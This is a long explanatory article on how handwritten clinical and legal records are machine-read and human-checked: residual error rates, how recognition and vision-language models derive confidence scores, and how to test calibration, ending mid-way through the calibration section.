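# Showing a machine's doubt to the people who check its reading of handwritten clinical and legal records

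## How are handwritten records transcribed and checked, and how many errors remain?

Hospitals, pharmacies, land registries and courts still keep a good deal of information in handwriting, from old deeds in bound county volumes to current ward charts. These records must be transcribed before anyone can search them or act on them from a screen. Clerks used to type all of them. Software now does part of the work through handwritten text recognition, a branch of optical character recognition (OCR), which also covers print. Because the software makes mistakes, organisations that use it commonly ask a person to check its output against the page and correct it.

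The person checking the machine's readings has a lot of correct text to get through and no obvious way of knowing where the mistakes are. Many recognition programs can estimate how likely each reading is to be right. A designer can show this estimate to the checker, for example as a percentage or a yellow highlight, use it only to choose which readings a person checks, or leave it out. How much the estimate can help depends on how many errors people leave without it. Researchers have measured such errors since the 1970s, mostly in clinical research.

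### One line of ink, from paper to database

In an invented example, a pharmacy clerk scans a handwritten prescription line, "Warfarin 2.5 mg once daily" (warfarin slows blood clotting). The reader, the software that turns images of handwriting into text, has only the scanned image to work with. Researchers call reading from a still image offline recognition. In online recognition, the software follows the pen while someone writes on a tablet. The order and speed of the strokes help the software a great deal, but a sheet of paper doesn't record them.

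*Evaluating the suitability of handwritten text recognition for industrial operations* (Martuscelli, Fantozzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The software cleans the image by turning it black and white, removing specks and straightening it. It cuts the writing into lines, words and then characters, measures the features of each piece, and picks the character that fits best. It may then correct the result against a dictionary, which for a pharmacy could be a list of drugs. Joined-up writing is hard to cut into characters because the software needs to separate a letter from its neighbours to recognise it, but needs to recognise it to separate it, a problem called Sayre's paradox. Many newer systems use neural networks that process a whole line at a time. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images, can transcribe an entire page by generating text.

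To go into a database, the prescription has to be split into fields, parts of a record that each have a single meaning, such as the drug, the dose and how often to take it. The machine reader can give each field, word or character a confidence score, which is a number for how likely the reading is to be right. It usually derives this score from probabilities the model already computes. A person, the checker, then compares the proposed text with the image and corrects it. Once the checker confirms the line, the database stores it, and whoever dispenses the next prescription will probably work from the stored dose without seeing the handwriting.

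A deed goes through the same steps but is harder to read. Suppose an entry from 1908 conveys "Lot 17, Block 4, to J. Harmon". Without a printed form, the machine has to identify where the entry begins and which words are the parcel number and which the buyer. Suppose it outputs "Lot 11". If the checker compares this with the image and corrects it to 17, the index will be right. Otherwise, a title searcher who looks up lot 17 will find nothing, and one who looks up lot 11 will find somebody else's sale.

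Martuscelli and colleagues tested a working version of this arrangement at a company that makes gene therapies and biologic drugs under contract. Operators there measure incoming bottles, caps and rings with a digital caliper and write the numbers on a printed form. In the redesigned process, the operator scans the form, uploads it and picks the matching template. The software displays the boxes it has located, and the operator confirms them. It then shows its reading in each box with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the operator corrects any errors. After these corrections, the software compares the measurements with the specification and computes their averages. Any misreading the operator overlooks is therefore used in deciding whether the bottles are fit for use.

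### Marks, false alarms and errors without a mark

The designer sets a threshold, and when a reading scores below it, the software marks the reading or sends it to a person. If the pharmacy sets the threshold at 0.90, the screen highlights any reading that scores lower.

The reader outputs the dose as "25 mg" with a score of 0.62. This is a marked reading, so it appears in yellow, and the checker looks at the image and sees the decimal point that the reader missed. The reader gets the smudged drug name right with a score of 0.81, which also appears in yellow. This is a false alarm, a correct reading that carries a mark. Checking it takes a few seconds and may make the checker trust the marks less. Now suppose the land registry uses the same threshold, and the reader misreads a lot number as "Lot 11" with a score of 0.97. It appears in plain black like the text around it. This is an unmarked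 error, a wrong reading whose score was above the threshold.

Raising the threshold marks more of the machine's errors but also more of its correct readings. The effect of a given threshold depends on calibration, which is how closely the machine's scores match its accuracy. If the machine is well calibrated, nine in ten of the readings it scores at 0.9 are correct.

A small invented batch shows how the remaining quantities fit together. The reader processes 1,000 fields and gets 50 wrong. It marks 100 fields, of which 30 are wrong and 70 are false alarms, so 20 errors go unmarked. The checker finds 27 of the marked errors and 5 of the unmarked ones, which is 32 out of 50. The catch rate, the share of the reader's errors that the checker finds, is 64 percent. Eighteen fields are still wrong afterwards, a residual error rate of 1.8 percent. In general,

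residual error rate = r × (1 − c) + s

where r is the reader's error rate, c is the catch rate, and s is the share of fields that the checker spoils by changing a right reading into a wrong one. The batch assumes that s is zero. Real checkers do sometimes introduce errors.

### Why the average error rate says little about harm

Developers of readers mostly report the character error rate, which is the number of characters wrongly inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of characters in the true text. The warfarin line has 26 characters, counting spaces, so dropping the decimal point (one deletion) and outputting "Warfarim" (one substitution) each give an error rate of 3.8 percent. But the lost point multiplies the dose by ten, while any pharmacist will recognise the misspelt name. If the lost point is the only error on a page of 2,000 characters, the error rate is 0.05 percent,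 and a developer could truthfully advertise the page as 99.95 percent accurate.

Character error rates also understate how many fields are wrong, because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. If each digit is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, then a number of n digits is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With two badly misread forms excluded, Martuscelli and colleagues found that the software got 8.72 percent of digits and 26.88 percent of values wrong. The values averaged about 3.6 digits, for which the formula gives 28 percent, close to the measured rate.

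The position of the error matters too. Across all their forms the software misread the first digit of four-digit values 0.13 percent of the time and the last digit 26.14 percent of the time. For the width of a bottle cap that is the better way round, since a wrong last digit shifts the measurement only slightly. A parcel number has no such forgiving end: lot 171 and lot 177 are different pieces of land. (The software also had the specifications to hand, and Martuscelli and colleagues suspect that it may have inferred some leading digits instead of reading them.)

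An average error rate can also hide how serious omissions are. In *Development of novel optical character recognition system to reduce recording time* (Soeno, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 38 Japanese paramedics, nurses and doctors recorded medication lists from pictures of pharmacy notebooks, once by photographing them with a phone application and once by typing. The application's error rate was 0.62 percent and the typists' was 1.10 percent, but the application's errors were more drastic. The typists mostly left out details, such as whether a medicine was a tablet or a capsule. The application's errors were all omissions in which it failed to recognise a drug's name and dropped the amount and unit as well, and five medicines went missing. The paper does not state whether the lists were handwritten, so this is evidence about the measure more than about handwriting. It is still relevant to confidence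 displays, because a medicine missing from the output has no score for a threshold to flag.

### What remains when people type and compare

The broadest baseline for error rates is *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a 2023 preprint by Garza, Williams and colleagues that pools papers published between 1978 and 2008. They found 93 papers that gave an error rate or enough information to compute one, and kept 84 after removing outliers. Judging by the preprint's categories, none of the methods routinely involved showing a confidence score to a checker.

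| Method | What happens | Errors per 10,000 fields, lowest to highest | Pooled error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | A person goes through a patient's chart and picks out the values | 70 to 2,784 | 6.57% (5.51 to 7.72) |
| Optical scanning | Software reads characters or tick boxes from a form | 2 to 358 | 0.74% (0.21 to 1.60) |
| Single entry | One person types the form | 4 to 650 | 0.29% (0.24 to 0.35) |
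| Double entry | Two people type it independently and a third settles differences | 4 to 33 | 0.14% (0.08 to 0.20) |

Ranking the methods by their pooled error rates is less reliable than the narrow intervals suggest. Very few of the papers were controlled comparisons. Most reported only their own study's error rate, and studies with high rates had less reason to publish them. Differences in how errors are counted can also change a rate by a factor of two or more. Garza and colleagues list several possible reasons why rates for optical scanning vary, including whether anyone verified the output and whether the people filling in the forms were trained to write on them. Their optical scanning category also combines handwriting with tick boxes, which are far easier to read, so its rate of 0.74 percent is not an error rate for reading handwriting.

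Abstraction has by far the highest error rate, partly because it requires more judgement than typing from a structured form. Instead of copying what is in a box, the person abstracting a chart has to decide, for example, which of three blood pressures to record for the study. In *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008) used double entry to check several databases at one academic medical centre and found error rates from 2.3 to 26.9 percent. They attributed the errors to typing slips and misinterpretation of the original document. A perfect reader would remove only the typing slips.

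Error rates vary widely between sites even when the procedure is the same. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports double-entry figures for four study sites. Double entry turned up 22,479 errors in about 1.06 million entered values (2.12 percent) at Dioro, but only 212 in 1.43 million (about 0.015 percent) at Gambissara. The paper also counts errors by participant, which a clinic needs if it wants to know how many patients are exposed to a wrong entry. At Dioro, 44 percent of participants had at least one error in their data.

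Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, examined tick boxes and handwriting separately, which the pooled data do not allow. They randomly selected 200 patients from 5,777 Danes who had received a hip replacement and filled in paper questionnaires. They processed the same 398 forms by single entry, double entry and scanning.

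In 21,608 tick-box fields, the scanner and double entry by two typists each made one error (0.46 per 10,000 fields), while single entry made eight (3.70 per 10,000).

Only one question required a handwritten answer, a health rating from 0 to 100, which 99 patients completed. The scanner made three errors on these ratings, single entry made two, and double entry made one. Paulsen and colleagues count each digit position as a data field, which gives 297 fields and a scanner error rate of 1.01 percent. If a field is instead defined as a unit with a single meaning, each rating is one field and the scanner's error rate is three in 99, or 3 percent, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.6 percent. There are too few errors to rank the methods, and Paulsen and colleagues say they cannot draw firm conclusions.

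In that study, the software stopped and waited for an operator on 20.2 percent of the handwritten ratings, compared with at most 2.2 percent for the tick-box questions. Three wrong ratings remained even after the operator had settled those cases. Paulsen and colleagues do not report whether the operator had settled those three or the software had accepted them without help. The true number of errors could also be slightly higher, because they went back to the paper originals only where the three methods disagreed. A numeral that the software and the typists all misread in the same way would have been counted as correct.

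### How good is a person at comparing?

A checker who compares a proposed text with an image is doing what the data-entry literature calls visual checking. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to single entry, double entry or visual checking, trained them, and had each enter 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about thirty times as many errors as double entry (2,958 percent more) and was not significantly better than single entry, which involved no checking. Because of the remaining errors, 66 percent of the students in the visual-checking group got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistent a questionnaire is, and some values were off by more than 0.40.

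It is uncertain how far this applies to checking a machine, because the students were checking their own typing against the sheets, and people may be unusually bad at noticing their own mistakes. A later experiment, in which students checked entries that someone else had typed, is closer to the checker's situation. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, entered 20 data sheets, planted errors, and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Some students compared the entries with the sheets by eye, some read the data aloud alone or with a partner, and some typed everything again. Retyping was substantially more accurate than any of the other methods. It was also slower, which is why many researchers do without it.

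Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, in *A comparison of error detection rates*, describe reading aloud as common in Japanese clinical studies, where it replaces or supplements double entry. One operator reads the keyed data aloud while another checks it against the record. In the 2019 experiment, one person reading aloud often did substantially better than a pair, and did better than silent visual checking on one type of data.

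Double entry probably works better because the second typist has to read the paper instead of agreeing with an existing reading. Blind re-keying applies the same idea to machine transcription by having a checker type a field from the image without seeing the machine's reading.

Double entry can miss errors when both entries agree, however. When Barchard and colleagues examined the errors that their double-entry students left, they found that the students had made the two sets of entries match each other but not the paper, sometimes by adding a new error. They suggest having a new person resolve mismatches. The West African study reports a final error rate of 0 percent at every site after a supervisor corrected the errors that double entry had flagged, but this rate counts only known disagreements. It would miss a scrawled 7 that both typists misread as a 1.

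### Recent readers on real forms

Martuscelli and colleagues tested their software on 20 forms containing 4,300 handwritten values, and it misread 1,312 of them, or 30.5 percent. Error rates on individual forms ranged from 13 to 68 percent. The two worst forms had high rates mainly because their operators wrote certain digits in an unusual way, and without those forms the average was the 26.88 percent given earlier. The values were fictitious, and only a few operators wrote them, so one person's handwriting could change the result considerably. The software was also far from the current state of the art. It combines twenty small neural networks with a method that compares pen strokes, whereas newer readers rely on large end-to-end networks. Its 30 percent error rate is therefore not a good estimate for a reader that a registry or hospital might choose in late 2026.

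The formula above applies to any reader, though. A checker who introduces no errors would have to catch 99 percent of the wrong values to bring a 30.5 percent error rate down to 0.29 percent, the rate for a single typist. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4 to 30.0 percent for human inspection in other disciplines. If checkers of handwriting missed that share of wrong values, between 5 and 9 percent of all values would still be wrong after checking. This estimate gives an order of magnitude at best, because the inspection rates come from other kinds of work. Martuscelli and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,312 misreadings their operators caught.

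Correction and validation took a little over six minutes on average for a form of 200 values, or just under two seconds per value. Excluding one unusually slow form, the whole process took 12 minutes and 39 seconds, compared with the operating team's estimate of an hour for the manual process. That hour includes looking up engineering drawings and averaging measurements on a pocket calculator, so only part of the saving comes from reading handwriting by machine. Still, a company that saves this much time will be tempted to use the software whatever the catch rate is, which is a reason to measure that rate.

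The operators in this test saw a confidence score in every box. Values that the software read correctly had an average score of 0.459, and misread values averaged 0.358. The difference is real, but the scores of the two groups overlap so much that Martuscelli and colleagues judged them too imprecise for deciding automatically which values need checking by a person. They did not compare operators who saw the scores with operators who did not.

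Recent evidence on hospital records themselves is thinner. In *Paper-Based Health Records* (2025), Carchiolo, Malgeri and Spadaro Sapari tried Microsoft's commercial document reader on sixteen anonymised reports from the general hospital in Catania. They trained a custom model on ten reports and tested it on the other six. The model had to find fields such as the admission date and the discharge diagnosis, which was harder because the same field could be printed on one report and handwritten on another. They concluded that general-purpose document readers cannot yet reliably extract data from such records, though they thought the layout of the forms could help a tailored system. A test on six reports can show that the software has difficulty, but the sample is too small to establish an error rate.

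None of these studies used deeds or court papers, so their error rates do not apply directly to those records. Printed forms have a separate box for each number, whereas a deed gives the parcel number in the middle of a sentence, often in a hand that nobody has written for a century. Martuscelli and colleagues cite earlier work on seventeenth-century notaries, whose irregular or degraded writing led to high error rates, and add that readers tuned to a particular writer can still make a notable number of mistakes. A registry could measure its own baseline error rate without much expense. Two people would independently type a few hundred entries from the images, and a third would settle the differences by going back to the page. The registry could then compare the result with what its reader and checkers had already stored.

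## Where does a confidence score come from?

A neural network that reads handwriting assigns a probability to every character it could output, and the software usually prints the most probable one. The confidence score shown to the checker may be one of these probabilities, a combination of several, or the output of a separate program that scores the reading afterwards. The dose "0.5" can score 0.60 or 0.84 depending only on how the software combines the probabilities of its three characters.

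### How a line-reading network assigns probabilities

Many networks that read a whole line use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which doesn't require cutting the line into letters first. Mor and Wolf (2018) describe one in *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR*. Its first layers turn the image into a row of narrow slices, one for every eight pixels of width, and later layers add context from both sides. For each slice, the network outputs a probability for every character in its alphabet and for one extra symbol, the blank, which means "no new character here".

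Choosing one symbol per slice gives a path. The software turns a path into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. With the blank written as a hyphen, the path "00-..-5" becomes "0.5". Blanks also keep double characters apart. The text "100" needs a blank between its zeros, because "1-000" collapses to "10".

The probability of a path is the product of its slice probabilities. Many paths collapse to the same text, so CTC adds them up:

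p(reading) = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T), summed over all paths that collapse to that reading

Here p₁ is the probability of the path's symbol at the first slice, and T is the number of slices. A standard algorithm computes the sum without listing every path, and a search then finds the most probable readings.

In an invented example, an image of "0.5" has a faint decimal point and is divided into only three slices. The network gives "0" a probability of 0.98 in the first slice and "5" a probability of 0.98 in the last. In the middle slice, it gives the blank 0.50, the point 0.40, "0" 0.05 and "5" 0.03. Three paths lead to "05", because the middle symbol can be a blank, a repeated 0 or a repeated 5. Together they have a probability of 0.98 × 0.58 × 0.98, or 0.56. The only path to "0.5" has a probability of 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.98, or 0.38. The reader therefore outputs "05", which is ten times the dose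 if someone takes it for 5. Both printed characters have a score of 0.98, and neither score reflects the 0.40 probability of a decimal point, because the point isn't in the output.

### Why a token need not match a character

A vision-language model generates its transcription one token at a time. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the image and the text it has generated so far. Software usually stores the logarithm of each probability, which often appears in documentation as a "log-probability" or "logprob".

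Frequency in the training text largely determines what counts as a token. Sarawgi, Garces Arias and Zotter (2025), in *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage*, built a token-based reader for Old Nepali manuscripts, many of them royal edicts. They used byte pair encoding, which starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair, until the vocabulary reached 500 tokens. General-purpose models have far larger vocabularies, in which "mg" may be a single token and "Warfarin" three, while "0.5" may be one, two or three tokens depending on the model. Some vocabularies can also split a single character, such as the "µ" in "µg", into two tokens because it occupies two bytes in the usual text encoding.

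A designer who wants to highlight a doubtful decimal point may have no score for it. If the model outputs ".5" as one token with a probability of 0.62, that probability doesn't show whether the point or the digit is in doubt.

Token scores also depend on the preceding text. Once a model has output "Warf", very few continuations are plausible, so "arin" can score close to 1 however badly the doctor wrote it. A fluent error can get a high score in this way. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in printed Greek and Arabic books, similar errors can differ in how much they depend on the image.

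Rules about what a field may contain can also distort the score. Suppose a nurse writes "nil" in a box that accepts only digits. The model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the letter "n", 0.04 to "0" and 0.01 to all other digits together. If the software rules out letters and rescales the digits' probabilities to add up to 1, "0" gets a score of 0.80. Dmitriev and Liba (2026), in *Native Association*, avoid this in a system that reads players' shirt numbers from sports images. After the model has generated its output under the rules, they run that output through the model again without the rules and record the unrestricted probabilities. In the nurse example, this would give "0" its original score of 0.04. The extra pass took about 150 milliseconds, a tenth of the time needed to generate the output.

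### Combining character scores into a field score

A checker usually works with fields, so the software has to combine several character or token scores into one score for each field. It can multiply them, take their geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of n scores), or take the minimum. The table applies these methods to invented readings.

| Reading | Character scores | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
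|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.5" | 0.99, 0.62, 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| "0.5 mg" | as above, then three at 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| "05", with the point dropped | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A drug name of 20 letters | all 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Averaging the character scores hides the doubtful decimal point. The geometric mean for "0.5" is 0.84, which looks fairly safe even though the size of the dose depends on a decimal point scored at 0.62. If the field includes the unit, the mean rises to 0.91 and passes the pharmacy's threshold of 0.90, although the decimal point is no clearer. Multiplying the scores has the opposite fault, because the product falls with every added character. At the same threshold, it would mark the long drug name as doubtful even though no single letter is.

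For short fields where one character can change the meaning, the minimum is the safest of the three. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) gives some support for not averaging. In its tests on questions about images, most of the useful information about uncertainty came from only some of the tokens in an answer.

The minimum token probability stops being a useful score when it covers too much text. In *HistoRAG*, Duan and Guo (2026) used a vision-language model to transcribe 36 scanned volumes of printed local history, and stored both the geometric mean and the minimum for each line. They used these line scores to decide whether a rare spelling of a name was probably a misreading of a common one. They report that the test became useless when they scored passages of several hundred characters, because such a passage almost always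 contains at least one token with a low probability. A single score for a whole page of a deed would have the same problem.

The method of combining token scores hardly matters for very short fields. Dmitriev and Liba compared the geometric mean, the ordinary mean and the minimum on shirt numbers of one or two tokens and found no important difference. The same may be true of a two-digit lot number, but a date or a dosing instruction has more characters, so averaging can dilute the doubt about any one of them.

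None of the three methods helps when the reader drops the decimal point, as the third row of the table shows. A model that generates tokens may sometimes assign a lower probability to the token it outputs in place of the point. The highlight would then fall on the 5, and the checker would have to notice the missing point before it. The reader can also skip whole stretches of text. Sarawgi and colleagues' reader had a character error rate of 4.9 percent, but it did much worse on lines of more than 120 characters, leaving out tokens in several places. When they cut such lines in two and ran the reader again, the errors fell from 23 to 4 in one line and from 30 to 2 in another.

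### Comparing the two best readings

Mor and Wolf's preferred score compares whole readings. If p₁ is the probability of the best reading and p₂ that of the second best, then

confidence = 1 − p₂ / p₁

The score is near 1 when the best reading is much more probable than the second-best, and near 0 when the two are almost equally probable. In the three-slice example, "05" has a score of 1 − 0.38/0.56, or about 0.32. The ratio can therefore expose a dropped decimal point that the character scores miss, as long as the network gave the reading with the point a substantial probability. If the cleaning step has already removed the point as a speck of dirt, a score computed from the cleaned image is unlikely to reflect the error.

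They preferred the ratio because the raw probability p₁ did poorly in their tests. They note that p₁ tends to fall as the image gets wider. Suppose a long drug name has a raw probability of 0.30 and its closest rival 0.01, while a lot number has 0.50 and its rival 0.45. By raw probability, the lot number is the safer reading. The ratio is 0.97 for the drug name and 0.10 for the lot number, which is much more sensible because the lot number's rival is almost as likely.

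Researchers commonly compare scores using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5, and 1 means that every correct reading ranks above every wrong one. AUROC measures only the ranking, so scores that are all too high can still have an AUROC of 1. Developers can often correct this fault afterwards.

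Mor and Wolf tested their scores on two standard collections of handwritten words, one in English by 657 writers and one in French by 1,300. The raw probability had areas of 0.493 and 0.544, about the same as chance, and adjusting it for image width didn't help. The ratio reached 0.913 and 0.949. These are strong results, but the network dates from 2018, and the tests provide little evidence about decimal points because short words and punctuation had been removed. The ratio's advantage should also shrink when a network gives its best readings very high probabilities. If p₁ is 0.95, p₂ can be at most 0.05, so the ratio score must be close to 0.95 or higher.

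Sarawgi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the top candidates for each token rather than for whole readings. This flagged about 27 percent of their model's errors. For over half of those, the right token was among the top three candidates, so a screen could have offered it to the checker. The method missed the remaining errors, which shows that a model can be wrong even when no other candidate is close in probability.

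A low score can also have more than one cause. In *A New View of the Output from Word Recognition* (2004), Schambach, who worked on postal sorting at Siemens, pointed out that a reader can't tell from a single number whether the writing was bad or two words were alike, such as the German place names Hamburg and Homburg. He proposed separate scores for the quality of the recognition and for the similarity of each candidate word. A checker has to handle these cases differently. Choosing between "Lot 11" and "Lot 17" requires a close look at one digit, while an illegible line may require consulting another document.

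### Asking a second model, or the same one again

A developer can also train a separate model to predict whether a reading is wrong. Mor and Wolf added such a branch to their network. They trained both parts on the same examples when the dataset was large, but with a small dataset the branch needs examples of its own. A reader that has memorised its training set makes no errors there, so the branch would learn that the reader is always right. On the two small handwriting collections, the branch did worse than the ratio, with areas of 0.793 and 0.818. On a million scanned dollar amounts, mostly printed, it did slightly better (0.998 against 0.987) when the test included badly cropped images that should not have reached the reader. A hospital with only a few hundred checked forms is closer to the small-dataset case.

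Totev and Ward (2023), in *Offline Detection of Misspelled Handwritten Words*, built a model that takes a handwriting image and a proposed text and outputs whether they match. They wanted to find spelling mistakes in school dictations, but a checker's software could run the same check on a machine reader's output. They trained the model on 100,000 computer-generated images of handwritten words, and in half the examples they changed a letter before generating the image. They set the model to catch 99 percent of mismatches and compared it with an ordinary reader whose output was checked against the expected text. When a third of the words were wrong, 64.6 percent of the new model's alarms were correct, against 56.7 percent for the ordinary reader. When a sixth were wrong, the figures were 43.1 and 34.4 percent.

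These averages include words with two or three altered letters. For words with one altered letter, only 52.0 and 29.7 percent of the alarms were correct, lower than for the ordinary reader. A lost decimal point or a 7 read as a 1 is an equally small change, and real misreadings may be harder to detect than random changes because the wrong character usually resembles the right one.

A confidence score can also come from agreement between repeated runs, which needs no training. The software asks a vision-language model for the same field several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how often the answers match. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) compare the original answer with five further ones and average the character accuracy. If the original answer is "0.5", and four of the further runs return "0.5" and one returns "05", exact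 agreement is 0.80 but the average by character is about 0.93, so partial credit again hides the missing decimal point.

The best recent comparison of these signals uses printed business documents. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extract fields from invoices, and it got about 27 percent of the fields wrong. He computed AUROC on 267 test fields.

| Signal | AUROC |
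|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 |
| Mean log-probability of the tokens | 0.705 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token-probability statistics | 0.880 |
| Classifier trained on signals from a conventional OCR program | 0.896 |
| Classifier trained on all signals | 0.928 |

Five runs take five times as much compute as one and allow only six different scores, from zero matches to five. The full system instead sends the document to the model twice, once requesting each field by name and once requesting whatever values stand out on the page. The first request tends to produce invented values for absent fields, and the second tends to miss inconspicuous values. Disagreement between the two results is informative because their typical errors differ.

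Kumar concludes that token probabilities are a poor guide, because a model can copy out badly recognised text with high confidence. Averaging them seems to have been a large part of the problem. In his own table, a classifier that used their minimum, spread and other statistics reached 0.880, although it also used the probabilities from the second request and the type of field. He also reports 99.1 percent accuracy on the most confident 80 percent of fields, which cannot be right as stated. Only 73.3 percent of all fields were correct, so the accuracy on any 80 percent could be at most 91.6 percent. His experiment needs to be repeated independently, preferably on handwriting.

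Different models can check each other in the same way, and so can further requests to a language model. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) describes software that averages the scores several verifying requests give to each extracted field. Like double entry by typists, all these methods miss an error that both readings contain. Two requests to the same model seem more likely to share an error than two systems trained by different companies on different data, but Kumar didn't compare the two.

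### Probing the model's internal states

A vision-language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each of its layers before it produces the final token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues trained a probe for each layer of two openly available models, kept the five best, and combined their predictions by voting. They tested the probes on questions about text in images and videos, for example on signs, charts and documents. Their main measure was the share of cases in which the system rightly gave an answer or rightly withheld one.

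| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probes of hidden states | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Separately trained judge model | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.604 | 0.455 |

The probes did best when the test questions resembled the training questions. A Qwen probe trained on charts, maps and web pages was right 76.3 percent of the time on that kind of material but only 53.7 percent on the other three datasets, where using agreement between runs was right 68.0 percent of the time. Training on the broadest dataset raised the probe's average on unfamiliar material to 66.8 percent. A land registry would therefore probably need to train a probe on its own deeds, with a checked transcription of each. It would also need a model whose internal states it can access,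 which rules out most models offered only over the internet. The final vote is a yes or a no, so the designer cannot adjust a threshold.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model for one. The model then generates "90" as text, just as it generates a drug name, and that number need not match the probabilities of the tokens in its answer.

Ferdous (July 2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two kinds of confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Both models have roughly two billion parameters, small enough to run on an inexpensive graphics card. They had to name the dish in each of 100 photographs, choosing from four options. He tested them on the clean photographs and on versions damaged in six ways (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution), each at three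 levels of severity. This gave 19 conditions per model and 3,800 answers in all. He measured internal confidence as the mean probability of the tokens in the answer.

Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and in many conditions its AUROC was about 0.5. Ferdous acknowledges that this may be partly due to the prompt, which contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of fifteen trial attempts, so he dropped the confidence question for that model.

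Internal confidence did far better in Qwen. Its AUROC reached 0.99 and never fell below 0.82 except on the darkest images. (Ferdous's summary gives a range of 0.92 to 0.99, but his full results include 0.82 and 0.85 under glare.) The highest values are weak evidence, because where AUROC was 0.99, the model had made only one or two errors in 100 answers. Conditions with more errors give better evidence, and AUROC was still 0.91 under severe glare (13 errors) and 0.96 under severe motion blur (seven errors). SmolVLM's results ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

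Both models failed under severe underexposure, with brightness cut to 15 percent and noise added. Qwen's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Its average stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. The AUROC of internal confidence dropped to 0.62 for Qwen and 0.54 for SmolVLM, and neither was clearly better than chance. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before an image reaches the model, which would be sensible for wards that photograph charts with a phone. He didn't test handwriting, and picking a dish from four options is much easier to score than transcribing a dose.

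The gap between stated and internal confidence may be narrower in other models. In Kumar's invoice test, GPT-4o's stated confidence was almost as good as its mean log-probability, though neither was good. Ferdous cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of language models tuned on human feedback was better calibrated than estimates of their token probabilities. Still, stated confidence came last in Kumar's comparison and for both models in Yao and colleagues' table, so a designer who can get token probabilities has little reason to rely on it alone.

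### Which products return scores?

Conventional OCR programs have long returned confidence scores. Mor and Wolf wrote in 2018 that virtually all commercial ones did. Vision-language models vary more in whether they return scores, and some researchers describe the systems they used in more detail than others.

| System | What it returned | Used or described by |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract, an open-source OCR program | A score for each character, based on its distance from a stored shape, and a combined score for each word | Mor and Wolf |
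| Amazon's Textract | A confidence score and a position for each word | Kumar |
| GPT-4o | On request, the log-probability of each token and of the five most probable candidates at each step | Kumar |
| Qwen3-VL, an open model that users can run themselves | The log-probability of each token | Duan and Guo |

Dmitriev and Liba, who compared their system with two versions of Google's Gemini, write that closed vision-language interfaces return no field score by default. This is consistent with Kumar's experience with GPT-4o, which returned token scores, so he had to build the field score himself. Ferdous quotes earlier researchers who couldn't get token probabilities from the versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude they tested.

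These accounts describe particular versions, some several years old, and may not describe what products on sale in October 2026 return. A hospital or registry needs to check the vendor's current documentation for the exact version it would buy. It should also ask what unit each score covers and how the vendor combines scores into one for a whole field, because a product built on a model can average or discard the token probabilities before the checker sees anything.

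## When does a score of 90 percent mean nine in ten?

A machine is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy. To check this, an organisation carefully transcribes a batch of fields by hand, compares the transcriptions with the machine's readings, and groups the readings by score in a reliability table. In the invented example below, a pharmacy has checked 1,000 fields.

| Score | Fields | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
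|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 700 | 0.98 | 665 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 150 | 0.92 | 126 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 100 | 0.80 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Below 0.70 | 50 | 0.55 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

This reader is overconfident in every row. When it gives a score of about 0.92, it is right 84 times in 100. The gap between score and accuracy is smallest in the top row, but the pharmacy is most likely to accept those readings without a second look. With an average score of 0.98, that row should have 14 errors in 700 fields, but it has 35.

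The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives rows with more fields more weight. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains it step by step. With the rows called bins, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − score_b|

where n_b is the number of fields in bin b and N is the total. For the pharmacy, this is 0.70 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 0.056.

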